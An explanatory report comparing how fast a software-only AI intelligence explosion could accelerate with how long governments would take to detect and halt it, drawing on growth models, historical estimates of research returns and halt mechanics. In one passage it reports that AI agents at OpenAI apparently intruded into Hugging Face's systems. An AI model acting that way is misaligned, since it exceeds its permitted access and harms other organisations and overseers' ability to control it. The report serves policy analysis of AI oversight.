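# How long a software-only intelligence explosion might last, and whether governments could react in time

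## The two durations being compared

A software intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress that comes from better algorithms, data and code, while the number of computer chips stays roughly constant. AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research faster or more skilfully. This had not begun as of September 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. If an explosion did begin, whether a government could stop it would depend on how long the government took to find out, decide and act, compared with how long the acceleration took to reach a dangerous point.

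### What AI researchers do

AI companies build their models by training them. A program works through huge amounts of data, or through millions of attempts at set tasks, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the human work around this process into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

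*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, describes what a typical month might look like. Most of the company's chips are used for one big training run. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, after even smaller runs to find bugs. Ideas that survive go on to larger tests, and the best end up in the big run. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments. Progress therefore uses both researchers' working hours and compute, the hardware used for training models, running them and doing experiments.

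AI has taken on some parts of this work faster than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding and running experiments to be easier to automate than choosing which experiments to run, partly because code can be tested quickly and research ideas can't. Anthropic's account of its own staff fits that expectation. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal.

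A company can get a more capable model by using more chips or by using better software on the chips it has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. On a graph of capability against training compute, an innovation such as better filtering of the training data shifts the whole curve to the left. Instead of using less compute, the developer can use the same amount as before and get a better model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700.

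Growth models of the explosion track software quality, which they write as A. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how A should weigh a cheaper system against a more capable one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency alone describes a "labour explosion", with ever more workers of the same ability. A single number for A can therefore hide whether a forecast is about a million competent researchers or one researcher more capable than any human, and these raise different concerns.

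*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. The main delay in the software loop is training a new model, which takes about three months, and smaller improvements to an existing model take much less time. Better chip designs take many months to manufacture, and new factories take years to build. AI companies also have ready access to their own workflows and data, which makes their research easier to automate than a chip maker's. A software explosion could therefore start first and run inside existing data centres, without any new construction that outsiders could see.

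### Good's argument and its missing premise

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord notes that the argument tacitly assumes this step repeats, with each system building a successor that is better than itself at building machines.

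Chan and colleagues describe the same loop in terms of staff. Once AI systems do research at an expert's level, a company can suddenly expand its research workforce by running very many copies of them. The copies find improvements that make the next systems cheaper to run or better at research, and the workforce grows again.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, though. Good's reasoning shows that a better machine could follow, but not how much better it would be or how soon it would arrive. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers added the assumption the argument needs, a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). That thesis may be false. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues observe that an explosion may not follow if ideas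 become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or if the loop comes to depend on something AI cannot supply, such as compute for experiments. Progress could then fade even if AI did all the research, so full automation and an explosion are separate events. Working out whether AI's improvements would outpace these obstacles requires growth equations.

Inconsistent vocabulary obscures the comparison. METR (2026), a group that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for a process that runs without people. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They call the weaker case "self-sustaining acceleration",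 in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues use "explosion" for the compression of years of advances into months or less. Governments would be dealing with a finite explosion, since the infinite version is a property of equations and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen.

### What "ten years of progress in one year" means

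The speed-up factor, k, is how many times faster AI progress is than a stated baseline pace. If k stays at 10 for a year, that year produces ten years of progress at the baseline pace. If k stays at 10 for only a month, that month produces ten months of progress, and the pace may then drop back.

The factor multiplies a rate, and software gains compound, so a factor of ten raises the level by much more than tenfold. For example, the 700-fold saving for GPT-2 over seven years is about 2.5-fold a year. Ten years at that rate would produce more than a 10,000-fold saving, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and at k = 10 this would happen within twelve months.

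A value of k means little without a baseline. A forecasting exercise by METR (2025) used past progress as its baseline, so a threefold speed-up meant that a year's worth of 2018–2024 progress happened every four months. METR measured that progress in "effective compute", the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up compute to match the newer model with the older algorithms. This counts added chips as well as better software. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead use a hypothetical baseline. They ask how many weeks a company with roughly fixed compute would need, without AI help, to make the software progress it would make in one week with that help. These baselines can give different values of k. If ideas are getting harder to find, the unaided company would be slowing down, so a tenfold speed-up relative to it would be less than tenfold relative to the historical record.

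k is the speed-up of research as a whole, not of any one task. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI makes the coding part of research about a hundred times faster, but they expect a far smaller overall gain because experiments still take time to run and somebody still has to interpret the results.

### Where the clock starts and where it stops

"How long would it last?" has no answer until someone fixes both ends of the interval, and forecasters fix them in different places.

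The earliest possible start is the first measurable speed-up, when k rises above its baseline by more than the measurement error. That may happen well before AI research can proceed without human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland start counting at the "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding work of AI research as well as the company's best coder, but thirty times faster and in many copies, while people still choose the experiments. A later model in the same family, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a similar milestone, the "Automated Coder", which marks the full automation of coding.

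Others start at full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research that human researchers do. Definitions of this point vary in strictness. Among those that Cunningham collected, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's requires systems that can stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Davidson and Tom Houlden's requires much more: enough AI to replace each human researcher with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking at thirty times human speed. Measuring from the second definition means starting later, when AI research is already accelerating quickly, so the same course of events will tend to give a shorter explosion. What Ajeya Cotra calls "adequacy" is at the other extreme. It is the moment when machines can just barely keep a field going on their own, and AI research could reach it without speeding up at all.

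Companies may also not use AI for all the research it can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues define automatability as AI's ability to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, and they add that companies might still employ people because of slow adoption or regulation.

One natural endpoint for the explosion is a speed, such as k = 10. Another is a level of ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland end with artificial superintelligence, which they define as a system whose lead over the best human professional, in every cognitive task, is twice the best professional's lead over the median one. A third is the point when the possible gains on the existing chips run out. Chan and colleagues hold that computational and physical limits must eventually make progress fade. Ord puts the end of the acceleration at the point where the generation time, which is the time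 from an AI system to the improved successor it helps build, can shrink no further.

These endpoints can be far apart in time. Progress might reach ten times the baseline pace, then stall for lack of new ideas before any system is clearly superhuman. It might also produce superhuman systems early and keep accelerating long afterwards. When the dangerous part begins matters more to a government than how long the explosion lasts in total.

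### Halt latency

Halt latency is the time from the first detectable sign of runaway progress to when a government-ordered stop takes effect. It would be very different for a domestic order than for an international agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, which governments could impose through their control over compute, and suggests that the United States might halt its own companies first and negotiate the rest afterwards.

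Carrying out the halt would take more than flipping a switch. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping is an institutional practice, which has to settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. Even when there is a stop button, people may not press it. Perez describes a man who died ten days after being caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button.

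For a government facing runaway AI research, the delay has five parts: noticing, judging, finding legal authority, carrying out the order and checking compliance.

Signs are hard for governments to notice because companies first use these systems internally. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify which indicators a company must report. A company may therefore record a sign some time before any official sees it, and that delay counts towards the latency.

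Officials would then have to judge whether the sign marks the start of an intelligence explosion or just an unusually good few months. They would have no agreed test for this, since Chan and colleagues leave a precise criterion to future work. An incident in July 2026 shows that an event can be detected before it is understood. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents four days later.

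Someone must then have the power to give the order. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's models. Perez notes that the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. The directive concerned access to finished models. Congress has passed no general law on halting AI systems, let alone one on halting research in progress.

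The same episode shows why carrying out an order is a separate step. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. An order against automated research would raise a similar problem, because someone would have to pick out the relevant workloads from all the others in the data centre. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop options for pausing specific workloads.

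The latency includes the time needed to check compliance, because a stop takes effect only when the work has ceased. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continues could take the lead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accordingly treats verification as equal to governance and enforcement in designing a global "pause button".

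These steps can overlap, and a government can complete some of them in advance. A reporting rule shortens the time a government takes to notice an explosion, and a statute passed beforehand can remove most of the search for legal authority. Halt latency therefore depends partly on preparation, although past emergencies give some idea of how long governments take.

### When a halt comes in time

Let T be the time from the first detectable sign to the dangerous level, and L the halt latency. A halt comes in time if

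T > L

T is the time from the sign to the dangerous level, not the length of the whole explosion. The sign may come before full automation if there is a ramp, a measurable rise in the pace of progress beforehand. Progress may reach the dangerous level long before the gains run out. People may disagree about what counts as dangerous, and a lower threshold makes T shorter.

In a hypothetical case where T is ten months and L is seven, the halt takes effect with three months to spare. If the company keeps its measurements to itself and outsiders can detect nothing for the first four months, T falls to six months and the halt comes a month too late, even though the explosion itself is unchanged.

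Both durations are uncertain, so the useful result is the probability that T exceeds L. Comparing only their central forecasts can mislead, since a government could respond in time in the typical case and still face a large chance of being late. A delay of a given length also allows more progress as the pace rises. At k = 10, a one-month delay allows ten months' worth of baseline progress.

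## Growth equations: how fast automated research could compound

Most mathematical models of a software intelligence explosion borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. E is effective research labour, which is the number of researchers weighted by their skill and speed.

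The exponent λ (lambda) is about adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is smaller, they achieve less than that, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) is about ideas becoming harder to find as software improves. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or the proportional rise in software quality per month:

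growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. Some gains are also only available once, such as removing duplicated text from training data, which AI companies have already done (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

A fixed staff would therefore make slower and slower progress. As Ord recounts it, Jones explained that technology kept improving anyway because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the human population to show how strong such a loop can be. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

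The same history shows that extrapolation can mislead. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data in 1960 and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population did not follow the curve.

### What full automation changes

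While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, E depends on A. Chan and colleagues assume that the two are proportional:

E = mA

where m is a constant. (They call it k, but k is the speed-up factor here.) The assumption is easy to defend if better software means cheaper software. When a company halves the compute a system needs to run, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. It's harder to defend if better software means more capable systems, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality there too, and concede that this is "potentially questionable".

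Substituting mA for E gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to m^λ. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress fades. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1, since r is λ/β.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. When software quality doubles, so does the research workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. Ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the pace roughly in half. Together, these effects make progress 1.31 times as fast as before.

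Davidson and colleagues describe r as the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles output, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits, so growth accelerates during only part of an S-shaped curve.

Tadepalli objects to representing all research labour with a single number, E. If E is just a total, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead splits AI research into many tasks that can't replace one another. Progress then requires gains in both efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of tasks it can do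 at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem of leftover human tasks by starting their analysis at full automation, but they still have to treat many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

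In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. For λ and β, they average historical estimates for three subfields of AI research. They assume software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

Each doubling raises the pace by a factor of 1.31, so the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. For the pace to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine and add up the series:

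4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then a doubling takes about two weeks, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, which could slow or prevent the acceleration. It also leaves out any sudden jump in pace at full automation, which would make everything happen sooner. The 4.5-month figure is based on progress made mostly by human researchers, so Chan and colleagues are in effect assuming that replacing all those researchers with AI would not immediately change the pace.

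Their own estimate of the AI workforce makes that look odd. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day, and an AI system produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That output is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. But the equation gives implausible results for an increase that large. With λ at 1.40, multiplying research labour by 1,000 would speed up progress about 16,000-fold overnight. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, and that the models may fail for very large amounts of labour.

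### How much time is left at a given pace

The same equation gives a simple rule for how much time remains. The derivation and the table below are this report's own arithmetic, not results that Chan and colleagues published.

Write g for the growth rate. Because g is proportional to A^(λ−β), a 1% rise in A raises g by (λ−β)%. A itself grows at rate g, so g grows at rate (λ−β) × g. It follows that 1/g falls by the same amount, λ−β, every month. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date, t*, and when 1/g reaches zero the growth rate is infinite. The pace is k times its starting value when 1/g has fallen to 1/k of its starting value, and at that point 1/k of the time is left:

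time to reach k times the starting pace = t* × (1 − 1/k)

time left = t*/k

Summing the whole series of doublings, rather than just nine, gives t* = 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months. Li and colleagues get the same figure. They also point out that the 4.5 months could instead mean the doubling time implied by the pace on the first day, rather than the time the first doubling takes, in which case t* is 16.65 months.

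| Pace compared with the start (k) | Months elapsed, λ−β = 0.39 | Months left | Months elapsed, λ−β = 0.1 | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 67.2 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 53.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 1.9 | 60.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 66.5 | 0.7 |

When the pace has doubled, half the time has gone. A government that waits for a fivefold speed-up before acting has 3.8 months left, and one that waits for a tenfold speed-up has less than two. Both figures count the months until the model breaks down by predicting infinite software quality. Any dangerous level of ability on the curve comes earlier, so within this model a government has at most t*/k.

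A jump in pace at full automation divides every duration by the size of the jump. If the pace immediately rises fivefold, the first doubling takes 0.9 months instead of 4.5, and t* falls from 19 months to 3.8. Progress reaches ten times the old pace after 1.9 months instead of 17. If k is still measured relative to the old pace, the time left at a given k is the same with or without a jump, so 1.9 months remain at ten times the old pace in both cases. The jump removes the slow early months, when a government would have had the most time to react.

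Li and colleagues show that permanently moving half of a company's automated workforce to other work, such as safety research, would delay the breakdown but not prevent it. With λ at 1.40, every duration would become 2.6 times as long, so 19 months would become about 50. To stop the acceleration altogether, the company would have to move a growing share of the workforce, reaching 47% when software quality has risen tenfold and 85% when it has risen a thousandfold.

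### Chance and the size of each improvement

The dates in the table look exact because the equation treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues instead model separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as software gets better. If each improvement raises software quality by 1%, the randomness averages out, and the breakdown comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each one doubles software quality, the breakdown comes after 19 months on average, but the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, and there is a 14% chance that it comes within a year. Nobody has measured which size is realistic, and Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

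If each improvement doubles software quality, the average time left before the breakdown is always about 4.2 times the current doubling time. This is another form of the t*/k rule, and the percentage uncertainty around it doesn't shrink as the breakdown approaches. Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes twelve months would have to begin while software quality still takes at least 5.6 months to double, if it is to be ready in 95% of cases. Their example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the response would have to begin before full automation.

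The size of improvements also affects how soon anyone could tell that progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement and knows the starting rate and what acceleration to look for. This observer, who has far more information than real officials would, has to decide between steady and accelerating progress with at most a 5% chance of error either way. With 1% improvements, this takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months. With improvements that double quality, it takes 17.3 months and leaves less than two.

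### How much depends on λ and β

The right-hand side of the table shows what happens if λ−β is 0.1 instead of 0.39. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace takes five years rather than seventeen months. Software quality would have to improve ten-billion-fold to get there, compared with about 370-fold when λ−β is 0.39. The pace may never rise tenfold, because the possible gains on existing chips could easily run out first.

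A value that low is quite plausible. Tadepalli puts the returns to efficiency research, r, at 1.07, barely above the threshold. If β stayed at 1.01, λ−β would be about 0.07 and t* almost eight years.

Knowing r wouldn't be enough to determine the duration either, which also depends on the difference between λ and β. Ord and Tadepalli both take λ to be at most 1, reasoning that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. With the value of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 makes β 0.72 and raises t* from 19 months to about 26. Halving both of the original exponents also leaves r unchanged, but raises t* to about 36 months. Tadepalli observes that software quality has no natural unit, so historical data can reveal ratios like r but not each exponent separately. Forecasts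 of how long an explosion would last are therefore less certain than forecasts of whether one would happen.

The uncertainty is also lopsided. Li and colleagues varied r across one published range, from about 0.7 to 2.1, and found that progress accelerated in 74% of cases. Among those, the median time to breakdown was 17.3 months, but 15% took more than five years and 7% more than ten. When r is just above 1, progress accelerates extremely slowly. The average over all cases would be infinite, so it wouldn't help a government judge how likely a fast explosion is.

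### Research happens in rounds

The equations so far assume that an improvement makes the AI researchers better the instant they discover it. Ord argues that this assumption hides the most important quantity, the generation time, because an improvement does nothing until it is part of a working successor. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but if the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. In AI research, the steps can last months.

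Suppose every round takes at least three months. At most twelve rounds fit into three years, and each one improves the software by a finite amount, however large, so software quality is still finite at the end. Software quality can grow towards infinity by a definite date (a vertical asymptote on a graph) only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T_n be the length of round n and A_n the software quality after it. Growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if it meets two conditions:

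- **The Zeno condition:** T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … adds up to a finite total.
- **The boundlessness condition:** A_n eventually passes every finite level.

Doing better on one condition can't make up for a shortfall on the other. The table gives an example of each combination. The row that meets both conditions is a 1985 example by computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The other rows use simple made-up numbers.

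| Length of successive rounds | Improvement in each round | Zeno | Boundless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … | Speed doubles | Yes | Yes | Vertical asymptote after 4 years |
| 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Quality doubles | No | Yes | No asymptote: 1,000 rounds take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4 |
| 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … | +1, +1/2, +1/4, … | Yes | No | Infinitely many rounds in 4 years, but a total gain of only 2 |
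| Always 3 months | +1, +1/2, +1/4, … | No | No | Quality creeps towards a total gain of 2 |

The seventeen-month calculation is the same kind of calculation as Solomonoff's example. If each doubling is one round, each round has to be 24% shorter than the last, so the rounds shrink from 4.5 months to about two weeks by the ninth and keep shrinking after that. This is a strong assumption about how AI companies work, and the equation doesn't make it explicit.

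Doubling times can fall even if the generation time stays the same. If every round takes three months but successive rounds multiply software quality by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time drops from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75. Progress accelerates fast but has no vertical asymptote. Ord concludes that such growth, faster than exponential but finite on every date, is the default for an intelligence explosion, and that growth with a vertical asymptote is much harder to achieve. Li and colleagues reach a compatible result by adding a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. They prove that any delay removes the asymptote. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

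None of this makes an explosion slow enough to be safe. Ord describes a process whose rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with software quality A multiplied by 2^A each time. It fails the Zeno condition, so it never has an asymptote, but if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or 25 months. He contrasts this with a process that does have an asymptote, because its rounds shrink very slightly faster, but whose improvements are tiny. If its first round takes a year, the asymptote is about a century away. Whether the curve would eventually become vertical is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI reaches a dangerous level.

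Ord also uses r differently. His r is the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β, whereas here r is λ/β. Both are above 1 in the same cases. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, both are about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. If both exponents were halved, λ/β would stay at 1.39 while Ord's r would drop to about 1.2.

### When rounds can't get any shorter

Ord doubts that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very fast, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, but they improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Their gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved too, and training a new model takes months.

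He therefore expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first people do the research, and software quality grows exponentially. As AI takes over, research approaches machine speed, so the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, if each round still improves software quality by the same percentage. Finally, software quality levels off as the possible improvements run out. The laws of physics might set the ceiling, but the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a shortage of training data could set a much lower one.

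A floor on the generation time breaks the t*/k rule. Take the 19-month example again, let each round double software quality, and suppose that no round can take less than a month. For the first six doublings nothing changes. They take 15.2 months, and the rule then gives 3.8 months until the breakdown. But the seventh doubling takes a month instead of 0.9, and so does every one after it. The pace never gets much beyond where it was, and in those 3.8 months software quality doubles three more times instead of infinitely many. Ten more doublings would take ten months. (This, too, is the reference's own arithmetic.)

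With a floor, t*/k underestimates the time available, so a government that relied on it would be erring on the side of caution. How much extra time it would have depends on when the floor takes effect and how much each round achieves. If AI systems become dangerous during the first six doublings, the floor makes no difference. A company that can start a new round only every three months, but improves its software a hundredfold each time, is still moving extremely fast.

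According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, Ord thinks that AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But Ord also points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring many of the same dangers.

Ord's analysis also implies that officials couldn't be sure from a few months of accelerating or slowing progress whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two longest stages of building a model, which are the initial training on huge amounts of data and the later training on tasks with checkable answers.

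## Estimates of research returns from the historical record

Whether a fully automated research loop accelerates depends on r, but nobody has observed one. Researchers therefore estimate r from years when people did the research, by comparing how fast research effort grew with how fast software improved.

If progress has been steady, the growth equation makes this easy. The growth rate of software quality is E^λ / A^β, which stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. So λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of software quality, and

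r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

In practice, A is usually training efficiency, or how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. Effort often includes compute for experiments as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues use round numbers in which efficiency, research staff and experimental compute all triple every year, which puts r at the threshold of 1.

### Language models, measured two ways

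*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Its two estimates for language models show how much the result depends on what counts as effort.

The first uses the publication record. Ho and Whitfill count each year's papers on natural language processing and deep learning in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of the papers' authors. For output, Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of improvement, with training efficiency roughly tripling each year. They can't fit a curve to a single average, so they start from broad assumptions, under which exponential growth is the typical outcome, and update them on the data. Computer chess would be easier to study because chess programs' ratings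 form a series over time.

This method gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three subfields, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, straddle it.

The second estimate uses OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means tripling every year.

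| Quantity | Growth rate | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Training efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Ho and Whitfill combine the two inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. Including employees' stock and excluding people who don't do research raises compute's share to about 75%. With a weight of 0.67 for compute, effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

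Both estimates cover the same subfield and use the same rate of improvement, but one is nearly twice the other because they measure research effort differently. One uses OpenAI's staff and compute, which grew faster than the publication record used by the other. Neither measure is clearly better. OpenAI was growing unusually fast, and it also used ideas from outside the company.

Both estimates also come from a period when compute was growing, whereas a software explosion would take place with a roughly fixed stock of it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour can only partly make up for missing compute, all their estimates fall by two-thirds, to below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

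### Ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from the record of past AI progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, because a growing automated workforce could be enough to keep software progress accelerating. They don't deny that ideas get harder to find, and their estimates, as Cunningham and colleagues report, imply that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself.

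Economists' best-known evidence on research seems to point the other way. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity was falling sharply across industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Farming and drug development have also needed far more research labour to progress at the same rate.

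Falling productivity shows that β is above zero, but r can still be well above 1. Chip density, for example, doubled about every two years, a growth rate of roughly 35% a year, while the number of researchers grew by about 7% a year. Applying the formula above to those figures gives an r of about 5. Chip progress didn't explode, because denser chips did not take over the work of chip researchers, and companies had to hire more people. The comparison with AI is loose, since Bloom and colleagues measure effort in money, which also pays for equipment. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour grows.

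### Gains that depended on more compute

The training compute of notable models rose about fourfold a year over the period these estimates cover. Researchers measure software progress indirectly, by working out how much of the improvement in models the extra compute can explain and attributing the rest to better software. They usually assume that capability depends on A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute, so that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale.

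In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They judged that better algorithms had a negligible effect on the rate at which models improve with scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by training models themselves. They removed one innovation at a time from a small, modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change from an older type of network, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested,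 such as better data, still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the two types of network at different sizes. The older LSTM processes text one piece at a time, while the transformer, which dates from 2017, is the basis of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest standard of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to transformers and another 3.7-fold to a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers can account for.

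That extrapolation goes far beyond the models they trained, the largest of which had 29 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers). A small error in their estimate of how LSTMs scale would change the result considerably. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

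If gains depend on scale in this way, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless the company gets more compute.

Reality is probably less extreme. A leading company's existing chips already allow very large training runs, so a new design that works only at large scale could be useful there immediately. But the company would lose the gains that came from an existing design, such as the transformer, becoming more valuable each year as training runs got bigger. Chan and colleagues conclude that the growth of compute biases r upwards, but they do not estimate by how much.

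### Errors in what gets counted

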